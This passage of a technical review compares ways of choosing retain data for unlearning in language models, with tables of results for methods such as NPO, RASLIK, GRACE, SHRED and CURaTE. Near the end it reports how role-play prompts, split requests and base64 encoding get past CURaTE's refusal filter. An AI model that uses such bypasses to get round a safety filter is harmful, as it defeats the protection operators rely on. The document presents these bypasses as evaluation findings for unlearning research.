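| Original model | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

With the new data, gradient difference gained more than 21 points on the retain questions. NPO's retain average stayed about the same, but NPO forgot far more of the target material, so it benefited too.

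This comparison can't show how much the broader retain set contributed. SUITE also adds reverse questions, which give the answer and ask for the event, to the forget data, and these probably account for much of the improvement in forgetting. The learning rate for gradient difference was also ten times lower on SUITE's data ($5\times10^{-7}$) than on the LKF-style data ($5\times10^{-6}$), which would reduce the damage to retained knowledge whatever the retain set contained.

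### Changing only the retain data

In a cleaner test in the paper's appendix, Peleg and colleagues trained JensUn++ on the Challenger topic, leaving out one kind of retain question at a time. They kept the forget data, the learning rate and the total number of examples seen the same.

| Retain questions | All test questions | Same form | Shared words | General knowledge | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 |
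|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1 | 36 | 70 | 86 | 44.0 | 33.2 | 64.8 |
| All kinds | 50.5 | 32 | 62 | 88 | 36.0 | 34.4 | 65.6 |
| Without same form | 48.5 | 30 | 64 | 86 | 36.0 | 30.8 | 64.8 |
| Without general knowledge | 50.0 | 33 | 66 | 86 | 32.0 | 32.8 | 66.4 |
| Without shared words | 49.5 | 31 | 68 | 85 | 40.0 | 32.4 | 64.8 |

Leaving out the form questions did the most harm, as Chang and Lee's results would predict. It lowered the score on tiers 1 to 10 by 3.6 points, but the score on the form questions themselves by only two. Chang and Lee similarly found that questions matched by form also protected the profession and linked groups.

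The effect is small, though. The two-point drop in the overall average is about 13 questions out of 650. Leaving out the shared-word questions raised the score on shared words by six points, or three questions out of 50, which suggests how much these results could vary by chance. Another possible reason those questions made little difference, according to Peleg and colleagues, is that the tier 0 questions also contain the word "Challenger", so the model still saw it in harmless contexts.

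JensUn++ is also a poor choice for detecting the value of retain data because it does so little damage. With all the retain questions, the unlearned model's average was only 0.6 points below the original model's. The same test with NPO would have allowed larger differences between the groups. Peleg and colleagues also didn't try leaving out the topical tiers or training on general knowledge alone. The second of these would have been the closest test of a general sample.

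### A counterpart for every forget example

Developers can take matching further by giving every forget example its own harmless counterpart. Sondej and colleagues did this to remove bad tendencies rather than facts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a harmless version of each of 371 question-answer pairs about animal abuse, changing as little as possible. A question about ways to torture a small animal became one about ways to nurture it, and a reference to drowning an animal became one to bathing it. For sycophancy, the retain set used the same 250 prompts as the forget set but paired them with impartial answers instead of flattering ones.

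The argument for such pairs is that the retain loss protects everything the two versions share. If all the forget examples concerned animals and none of the retain examples did, the model could lower its total loss by answering badly whenever a question mentioned an animal. With matched pairs, the two sets differ only in the cruelty, so answering that way would raise the retain loss.

The results don't show that matching is worth the effort. Sondej and colleagues also tried the ordinary safe question-answer pairs that came with the animal-abuse data, and these worked about as well. The version of *RepSelect* they tested doesn't train on the matched pairs, so its success isn't evidence for them. It computes an update from the forget set and weakens that update's strongest directions, since ordinary text tends to share them. Only the competing methods trained on the matched pairs, and their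 models had forgotten much less than *RepSelect*'s after an attacker fine-tuned them.

Peleg and colleagues paired their data differently, training on each retain question alongside a forget question in the same style and matching each form question with the forget question it was based on. Without this pairing, NPO left 28% of the Challenger facts recoverable instead of 12%, and gradient difference left 40% instead of 4%. The retain averages rose slightly for both methods but fell by about two points for JensUn++. Pairing therefore helped mainly with forgetting, perhaps because training on two similar questions together makes the model learn which facts distinguish them.

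The relearning tests in *BLUR* suggested that retain examples this close to the forget set can also bring forgotten facts back. After making Llama forget all four topics at once, Peleg and colleagues fine-tuned the models on their own retain questions with cross-entropy. The share of recoverable facts rose from 35% to 51% for NPO and from 38% to 62% for gradient difference, but only from 8% to 11% for JensUn++. The results don't show whether the closest questions caused most of the increase, because the fine-tuning used the whole retain set.

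### Protecting close neighbours in a second stage

Close neighbours of the forget examples are hard to protect while the forget loss is active, because the same change to the model often lowers performance on both. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by treating close and distant retain examples separately. Its experiments use classifiers whose classes are grouped into superclasses. Suppose such a classifier has to stop recognising roses as flowers but still recognise tulips as flowers. Almost anything that makes it reject roses will also make it more likely to reject tulips, while its recognition of lorries will be much less affected.

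The algorithm first raises the loss on the forget set while preserving accuracy on the distant examples, but allows accuracy on the close neighbours to fall. It does this with an augmented Lagrangian, a method that penalises violations of a constraint and adjusts the penalty until the constraint holds. The second stage restores accuracy on the close neighbours, using only updates that shouldn't undo the forgetting.

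Keeping the average forget loss constant isn't enough for this, because the loss could fall on some forgotten pictures and rise on others. The second stage in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* therefore replaces the forget loss $L_f$ with

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_f(\theta)+\alpha\,W_2^2\big(P_{\bar\theta},P_\theta\big),$$

where $P_{\bar\theta}$ and $P_\theta$ are the distributions of the loss over the forget set for a reference model and the current one, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The Wasserstein-2 distance $W_2$ measures how far one distribution must move to become the other. For two lists of $m$ losses, each sorted from smallest to largest, it is

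$$W_2^2=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(\ell_{(i)}-\ell'_{(i)}\big)^2.$$

If the model relearns a few pictures, the low end of the list changes and the distance grows, even when the average stays the same. Cheng and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much accuracy the model can regain on the forget set, and the limit is tightest at $\alpha=1$. In their experiments, accuracy on the forget set stayed at zero while the second stage restored performance on the neighbours.

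For a language model, this approach would mean using a general sample during unlearning, then a small set of close neighbours. SUITE's relearning results show the danger of doing this with ordinary cross-entropy. The constraint on the forget loss is meant to prevent relearning, but Cheng and colleagues tested it on classifiers, not on text.

### From near topics to distant ones

SUITE's held-out tiers give the best evidence on whether retain examples also protect knowledge they don't cover. Peleg and colleagues made three models forget the four topics in turn, training on retain questions of every kind except tiers 11 to 15. The table shows the percentage of the original model's score that each unlearned model kept.

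| Model and method | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15, not trained on | Same form | Shared words | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 39 | 88 | 82 | 85 | 101 | 99 |
| Llama, NPO | 55 | 73 | 79 | 64 | 95 | 99 |
| Ministral, gradient difference | 31 | 65 | 66 | 60 | 100 | 95 |
| Ministral, NPO | 65 | 64 | 75 | 66 | 102 | 93 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 47 | 75 | 73 | 73 | 90 | 87 |
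| Qwen, NPO | 23 | 48 | 45 | 35 | 103 | 79 |

The model retained about as much knowledge in the distant tiers as in tiers 1 to 10, although it had trained on questions from the nearer tiers. Training on near topics may have protected distant ones too, or unlearning may have damaged the distant topics less to begin with. A run without retain data could distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

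Including questions about a topic in the retain set gave that topic little visible advantage over others. When a method did serious damage, as NPO did on Qwen, it damaged the trained and untrained tiers almost equally. JensUn++ kept at least 90% of the original score on both tiers in all three models. The unlearning method evidently mattered more than whether a topic was in the retain set.

Retain examples from tiers 1 to 5 did not protect tier 0 knowledge. With the LKF-style data, the models trained on questions about Columbia, Apollo 1 and Chernobyl, but not on Challenger's earlier flights. The original model answered 44% of the tier 0 questions correctly. After unlearning, four of the six methods, including JensUn++, scored zero, and the other two scored 12% and 16%. JensUn++ gave its standard refusal when asked the year of the shuttle's first flight. When its training included tier 0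 questions from SUITE, its score rose to 36%.

The form questions support Chang and Lee's finding on two further model families. In most rows, these questions lost at least as much as tiers 1 to 10 and much more than general knowledge, even though they are unrelated to the forget topics and the retain set contained other questions of the same form.

### What a general sample is likely to miss

Facts about the same person or thing as the forget set most clearly need retain examples of their own. If examples about Columbia can't protect what a model knows about Challenger, random web pages are unlikely to do better. A developer who wants to keep those facts has to include some of them in the retain set, which means making the difficult decision of which facts are about the shuttle and which are about its final flight. The lower virology scores after training on WikiText seem to show the same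 problem for a whole subject rather than a single person or thing.

Whether retain examples need to match the form of the forget questions is less certain. OpenWebText and WikiText state many birth dates and capitals, but seldom as short questions with short answers. Ordinary biographies may offer some protection if damage depends on the relation between a person and a date, as the paraphrase test suggests, but they will offer less if it depends on the exact wording, as the weak overlap between translations suggests. Matching questions are at least easy to produce, because a developer can put unrelated names into the forget questions. They need little filtering, since a question about Mandela's birth is unlikely to reveal anything about Rowling, and they could be reused for later requests about other people.

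If filtering has removed harmless uses of the forget set's words, a developer can search a larger corpus for pages about Challenger Deep or the Dodge Challenger and add a few to the sample. General knowledge seems to need far fewer examples of its own. With the LKF-style data, which had no general-knowledge questions, five of the six methods stayed within two points of the original model's 86% on a general-knowledge test, while gradient difference fell to 64%.

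The gap in form may disappear when the forget set is running text, because a general sample has roughly the same form. Klochkov's models unlearned BBC articles while training on OpenWebText, which is also web prose, and kept most of their knowledge of other BBC articles. The shared form might be part of the reason, but no experiment has tested this. The forget sets for Chang and Lee's public figures and SUITE's events use short questions, the form for which a sample of web pages is at its greatest disadvantage.

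## Selecting, mixing or omitting retain data

A general pretraining sample can miss facts close to the forget set, while a topical split can miss almost everything else. A developer who wants to protect both can mix the two sources or use the model's gradients to pick retain examples from a larger corpus. Some recent methods use no retain set.

### Mixing general and subject-specific text

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tried to remove WMDP's hazardous knowledge from the small model Gemma-2-2B. They had trouble using the benchmark's own corpora and WikiText, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. They suspect that the forget and retain texts differed in too many ways besides hazard. For example, research papers have abstracts and methods sections, unlike Wikipedia articles. A method can then lower both the forget and retain losses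 by learning to tell papers from articles, and the model may still answer short test questions about the hazardous content.

To remove such cues, they had Gemini Flash write question-answer pairs from each forget and retain corpus, then used the hazardous pairs as the forget set. After trying several datasets and combinations, they settled on a retain set that was half harmless subject-specific questions and half WikiText. They report no scores for the combinations they rejected, so their search supports mixing in general more than an even split. They measured retention on 40% of the MMLU questions. Virology and computer security contribute little to that score, so we can't tell from it how well the subject questions protected the knowledge that RMU had damaged most.

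The exact proportion may not matter much. Take the earlier model with two weights and add a third that neither kind of knowledge depends on heavily. The curvature is then $\mathrm{diag}(100,1,1)$ on general text and $\mathrm{diag}(1,100,1)$ on topical text, and lowering any of the three weights helps forgetting equally. If a share $m$ of the retain data is topical, the retain loss has the curvature

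$$H=(1-m)H_{\text{general}}+m\,H_{\text{topical}}.$$

The table shows the damage from a step along $-H^{-1}g$, scaled each time to give the same forgetting progress of 0.2.

| Topical share of retain data | Damage to general ability | Damage to topical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| 1% | 0.011 | 0.229 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 50% | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.010 |

Making 10% of the retain data topical prevents 94% of the damage to topical knowledge, and raising that share to 50% changes little. But this depends on the third weight, which the update can change without harming either kind of knowledge. Without that weight, an even mixture damages each kind of knowledge by 0.505, the same amount as plain gradient descent with no retain data.

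*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* also combines the two sources. Its retain set for TOFU contains questions about other invented authors plus WikiText, and its set for WMDP contains harmless academic papers plus WikiText. The idea comes from TOFU's tests, which cover both the other authors and world knowledge.

Proportions work differently in this method, which blocks changes along the activation directions that the retain text uses. Adding text can only widen this protection. If the neighbouring examples use a direction heavily enough, the method protects it however much WikiText the set also contains. However, each added text can also reduce the changes available for forgetting. If the forget text uses only protected directions, no permitted change can affect it. Retain text close to the forget set is the most likely to cause this.

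### Retrieving examples by their gradients

Mixing still requires somebody to supply the topical part. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, start from a situation in which a developer has seen the model produce something unwanted but has neither a forget set nor a retain set. Their method, RASLIK, searches the training corpus for both:

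1. It computes the gradient of the loss on the unwanted output, $q_y$, and the gradient for each training example, $g_x$.
2. It compresses each gradient by taking its product with 65,536 random vectors of plus and minus ones, then shuffles and normalises the results.
3. It multiplies the compressed vectors to estimate the cosine similarity between $q_y$ and each $g_x$.
4. It puts the examples with the highest similarity in the forget set and those with the lowest in the retain set.

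The similarity estimates influence, with a positive value meaning that a training step on the example also makes the unwanted output more likely, and a negative value meaning that it makes that output less likely. Compression with $k$ random vectors adds an error whose variance is of order $1/k$, so the typical error here is roughly 0.004.

This is a strange way to choose what to protect. In the earlier calculation with capital cities, the facts most similar to the forgotten one were most at risk. RASLIK's retain examples have the lowest similarity, often below zero, so to a first approximation forgetting should harm the model's performance on them least, or even improve it. Training on them with cross-entropy should mainly help the model forget.

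Liu and colleagues' results partly support this. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B on ordinary instructions mixed with material to be forgotten. In one dataset, any prompt that began with "Howdy!" had a science-fiction answer, and in another the material described an invented world. They compared RASLIK with a version that used the same forget set but chose retain examples at random. Across the eight combinations of model, dataset and retain loss, RASLIK's retain examples improved forgetting in seven and retention in five. On average, word overlap with the reference answers fell by 0.016 on forget questions and rose by only 0.005 on retain questions.

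They ran the same comparison on TOFU with gradient ascent and a cross-entropy retain loss. The forget set contained all 200 invented authors, and the retain data were ordinary instructions. In the table, lower forget scores and higher retain scores are better.

| Choice of examples | OLMo, forget | OLMo, retain | Pythia, forget | Pythia, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forget and retain sets | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
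| Keyword search | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Text embeddings | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| True forget set, random retain set | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| RASLIK forget set, random retain set | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| RASLIK forget and retain sets | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

On Pythia, RASLIK's retain examples cut the forget score by more than half and slightly improved retention. On OLMo, they only improved retention a little, and forgetting got slightly worse. The abstract's claim that RASLIK consistently beats the alternatives, including the true forget set, is therefore too strong. The claim relies partly on Pareto optimality, meaning that no rival both forgets more and retains more. In one of the "Howdy!" tests, random selection was also Pareto optimal, because the model had forgotten so little.

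None of these tests covers neighbouring knowledge. The forget set contained every TOFU author, so there were no similar authors left to retain, and the retain questions were general instructions.

### Covering what remains

Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, object that RASLIK scores each example separately, so it can pick many that are nearly the same, and that being unlike the forget set doesn't make an example useful for retention. GRACE tries to choose a retain set that represents the rest of the corpus:

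1. It averages the gradients of 10 or 20 unwanted examples to get a forget direction, $g_f$, and compresses all gradients as RASLIK does.
2. It collects the training examples closest to $g_f$, four times as many as it needs. From this pool it picks forget examples one at a time, each time looking for the one that best accounts for the part of $g_f$ not yet covered.
3. It removes the whole pool from the retain candidates.
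4. It subtracts the forget direction from each remaining gradient:

$$g_x^\perp=g_x-\frac{g_x\cdot g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\,g_f$$

5. It sorts the resulting vectors into 10 or 20 clusters.
6. From each cluster it picks ten examples whose combined vectors come close to the cluster's average.

If $g_f=(1,0)$ and a candidate's gradient is $(3,4)$, for example, step 4 leaves $(0,4)$. GRACE then judges the candidate only by this remainder.

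Bushipaka and colleagues say that this excludes content aligned with the forget direction, but the subtraction affects only which examples are chosen. During unlearning, the model trains on the chosen text, whose gradient is still $(3,4)$. A retain example can therefore pull the model back towards what it should forget, although removing the closest examples in step 3 makes this less likely.

GRACE was tested on two corpora. One had 100 Harry Potter examples from MUSE mixed in among 15,000 general instructions, and the other had 200 WMDP biology questions among 20,000 medical ones. GRACE was compared with RASLIK and with a method that used text embeddings to select the least similar examples as retain data. It had the best utility score in six of eight combinations of model and unlearning algorithm. Most gains were smaller than the one with gradient difference on Llama-3.1-8B, where GRACE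 scored 0.46, against 0.30 for RASLIK and 0.21 for embeddings.

The clearest evidence about retain data comes from an experiment in which Bushipaka and colleagues combined the forget set from one method with the retain set from the other, using Llama-3.1-8B and SimNPO throughout. The last two columns show utility on held-out questions.

| Forget set | Retain set | Medical corpus | General corpus |
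|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | GRACE | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| RASLIK | GRACE | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| GRACE | RASLIK | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| RASLIK | RASLIK | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Replacing RASLIK's retain set with GRACE's raised utility in all four comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.07. The forget set also mattered, probably because many of the retrieved examples were wrong. On the general corpus with Llama, GRACE had to retrieve 90 more Harry Potter examples, but only 42 of the 90 it chose were about Harry Potter. The other 48 were ordinary instructions, which the model was then trained to forget.

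The experiment lacks the most important comparison, a random retain set. Both methods compared with GRACE deliberately choose examples unlike the forget set, so GRACE may have done better only because its examples were more representative. A random sample is also representative and takes no work to select. Leaving out the clustering step made no difference with SimNPO and lowered utility by only 0.01 to 0.02 with RMU. Leaving out the subtraction weakened forgetting with SimNPO, from 0.95 to 0.91 on the medical corpus, but slightly improved utility.

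The retain sets also had only 100 or 200 examples, used over 200 training steps in batches of eight. Selection matters more when there are so few examples, so a developer who can draw thousands from a general corpus may gain much less from it.

### The cost of searching a corpus

Liu and colleagues report that RASLIK takes 42 seconds to compare one unwanted output with 52,000 training examples, against 6,480 seconds with uncompressed gradients. Embeddings take 6 seconds and keyword search takes 8. However, RASLIK's 42 seconds exclude an earlier, slower stage that computes and stores the training gradients. In Bushipaka and colleagues' experiments, a full selection from about 20,000 short examples took 36 minutes with RASLIK and 37 with GRACE. On the smaller corpus, the times were 26.5 and 25 minutes.

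At that rate, 100,000 candidates would take about three hours on one graphics card, and their compressed gradients, at 0.25 MB each, would fill 25 GB. A billion candidates would take more than three years and fill 250 TB. A developer might need the larger search to find every training text behind an unwanted output, but can choose retain data from a random sample of manageable size. However, stored gradients become less accurate with each unlearning request, because the gradients change whenever the weights do.

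Both papers also computed gradients only for the small adapter matrices through which the models had learned the target material. It is less clear how well the search would work for knowledge from pretraining, which is spread across all the weights.

### Using the forget text as its own retain data

In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) avoid searching for retain data by taking it from the forget set itself. They argue that only some words in a text carry the information to be removed. In "Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951", the date is specific to this person, while "was born on" is ordinary English. The ordinary words are usually easier for a model to predict, even after it has memorised the sentence.

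SHRED first records the original model's probability for each token in a forget text. It normally marks the half with the lowest probabilities for forgetting and keeps the rest as anchors. It leaves out the question and the opening words of documents, where the model has too little context to predict well.

It then builds a target distribution $q_t$ for each position $t$. At an anchor, the target is the original prediction. At a position marked for forgetting, SHRED removes the memorised token and rescales the other probabilities. Suppose the model gave "June" a probability of 0.8, and "March" and "August" 0.1 each. The new target is 0 for "June" and 0.5 for each of the others. To protect against paraphrases, a stronger version also removes the other most likely tokens. Training minimises

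$$L=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q_t\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big),$$

so one loss handles both forgetting and retention. In practice SHRED computes it over only the most likely remaining tokens, which saves memory.

The anchors help preserve utility. When Hu, Rostami and colleagues marked every position for forgetting, TOFU utility was worse at the same level of forgetting than when they marked 50% or 75%. Models unlearned with SHRED also resisted relearning better than those unlearned with NPO or RMU. After fine-tuning on 40 of the forgotten examples, the average probability of the correct answers rose by 0.15 with SHRED, 0.47 with NPO and 0.67 with RMU, compared with 0.05 in a model that had never been trained on the forget set.

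But the anchors come only from forget texts. The anchor "was born on" can reveal damage to grammar and common phrases, but it contains nothing about where another author was born. The TOFU results show this gap. The first three rows below give the average probability of the correct answers, and the last gives the combined utility score. CEU and gradient difference both trained on TOFU's retain set.

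| Questions | Original | Retrained | CEU | Gradient difference | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained invented authors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Real authors | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| World facts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Combined utility | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

SHRED has the best combined score but the worst score on the retained authors, who are the forget set's closest neighbours. Hu, Rostami and colleagues attribute its gains on the other questions to partly reversing the narrowing caused by fine-tuning on invented authors. This reversal could also explain the drop on retained authors, since the model learned about them only through fine-tuning. A deployed model whose knowledge all came from pretraining would have no such fine-tuning to reverse, so the gains might not recur.

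Predictability is also an imperfect guide to what a token reveals. In one example, the model unlearned with SHRED answers that the author was born on March 25, 1951. Only the year is still correct, perhaps because it was predictable enough to serve as an anchor.

On the MUSE-Books retain questions, SHRED scored 51.9 and the original model scored 66.9. SHRED was slightly ahead of SimNPO (51.2) and well ahead of NPO (44.6), both of which used retain data. But Klochkov's mean teacher, with OpenWebText as its retain set, scored 59.1 on the retain questions and slightly lower than SHRED on the forget questions (22.0 vs. 23.7). Comparing the two papers' results is fairly safe because the original and retrained models have the same scores in both. The comparison still can't isolate the effect of the retain data, because NPO with OpenWebText scored only 37.2 on the retain questions.

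On MUSE-News, SHRED's retain score was 38.9, while all of Klochkov's runs scored close to 50 or higher. The original model scored 55.2. Some of Klochkov's runs had forgotten few of the facts, but all of them had lost at least as much of the articles' wording as SHRED had.

SHRED's claim to set a new standard on all four of its benchmarks doesn't fully hold in the main table either. On RWKU, CEU with retain data forgot slightly more (26.5 against 27.7) and kept a higher utility score (58.2 against 56.5). But SHRED worked reasonably well on all four benchmarks, whereas CEU collapsed completely on MUSE-Books. The RWKU utility score combines broad tests such as MMLU and leaves out the benchmark's neighbour questions, which would have been the best test of the anchors.

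Hu, Rostami and colleagues consider WMDP outside SHRED's scope. SHRED lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions by only about three to five points without seriously reducing MMLU accuracy. It can remove only what the forget text states, and many WMDP questions ask about things that the WMDP corpus never mentions.

Dropping the retain set removes the work of curating it but doesn't save computing time. A typical TOFU run on a one-billion-parameter model took two to four hours on one GPU, and runs on eight-billion-parameter models took 16 to 36 hours. The TOFU run used about 10,000 steps with two examples each, or 50 passes through the 400 forget examples.

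### A filter in front of the model

*CURaTE* needs no retain data after deployment because it never changes the model. It uses a small text-embedding model to compare each prompt with a list of forget requests. If the prompt is similar enough to any request, the system returns a refusal such as "I don't know". Otherwise, the original model answers.

It is difficult to tell a rephrased forget question from a harmless one that looks similar. The paper's embedding model was trained on 6,000 general questions before deployment. A language model rephrased each question and wrote look-alikes with different answers. Training moved the rephrased versions closer together and pushed the look-alikes apart. Without the look-alikes, the filter still caught nearly every forget question but blocked far too many others. These pairs serve much the same purpose as neighbour examples in a retain set, but the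 developer prepares them once for all future requests.

On RETURN, CURaTE processes a round of requests from three people in 0.04 seconds, compared with almost four minutes for gradient difference, and adds 0.01 seconds to each prompt. After three rounds of TOFU requests, its answers about forgotten authors had an overlap of 0.043 with the correct ones, down from 0.509. On retained authors it scored 0.961, against 0.973 for the original model and 0.815 for NPO with retain data. Its scores on real authors and world facts didn't change.

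The filter still sometimes refuses neighbouring questions by mistake. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the score on harmless look-alike questions fell from 0.701 to 0.593, although the model's knowledge did not change. A stricter threshold for refusal would block fewer of these questions but let more forget questions through. Averaged over four benchmarks, the filter caught 93% of the forget questions, and 90% of the prompts it blocked were correctly blocked.

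These results measure the system's output. The paper's stated aim is to stop the model from revealing the information, not necessarily to erase it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter, so the method does not protect open-weight models. Users of a hosted service can also try to get past the filter. At a threshold of 0.8, it caught 78% of prompts that asked the model to play a role but only 41% of those that split the request into parts. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised these figures to 96% and just over 65%. The filter missed most prompts in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

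The adapters in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* have a related weakness. They alter the model's activations but leave its weights frozen, so removing the adapters restores the original model exactly.

### Why thorough removal needs general text

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee that knowledge is gone. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their predictions on both languages nearly matched, so by that measure unlearning had succeeded. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so its weights must have kept something useful. A randomly initialised model trained to imitate the English-only one showed no such advantage.

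They use this result to make unlearning harder to reverse. After unlearning, they damage a copy of the model and train it to imitate the undamaged version on broad text. For WMDP, they shrank every weight by a quarter. The training text was 70% web pages and Wikipedia articles, 29% chat conversations and 1% questions about Wikipedia, so it also covered the chat format, which OpenWebText and WikiText mostly lack.

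General text matters more here than in an ordinary retain loss, because training on it has to restore the damaged copy's abilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues found that the method made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn in every setting they tried, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 4.88%. They think they trained the copy on too little text, equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus.
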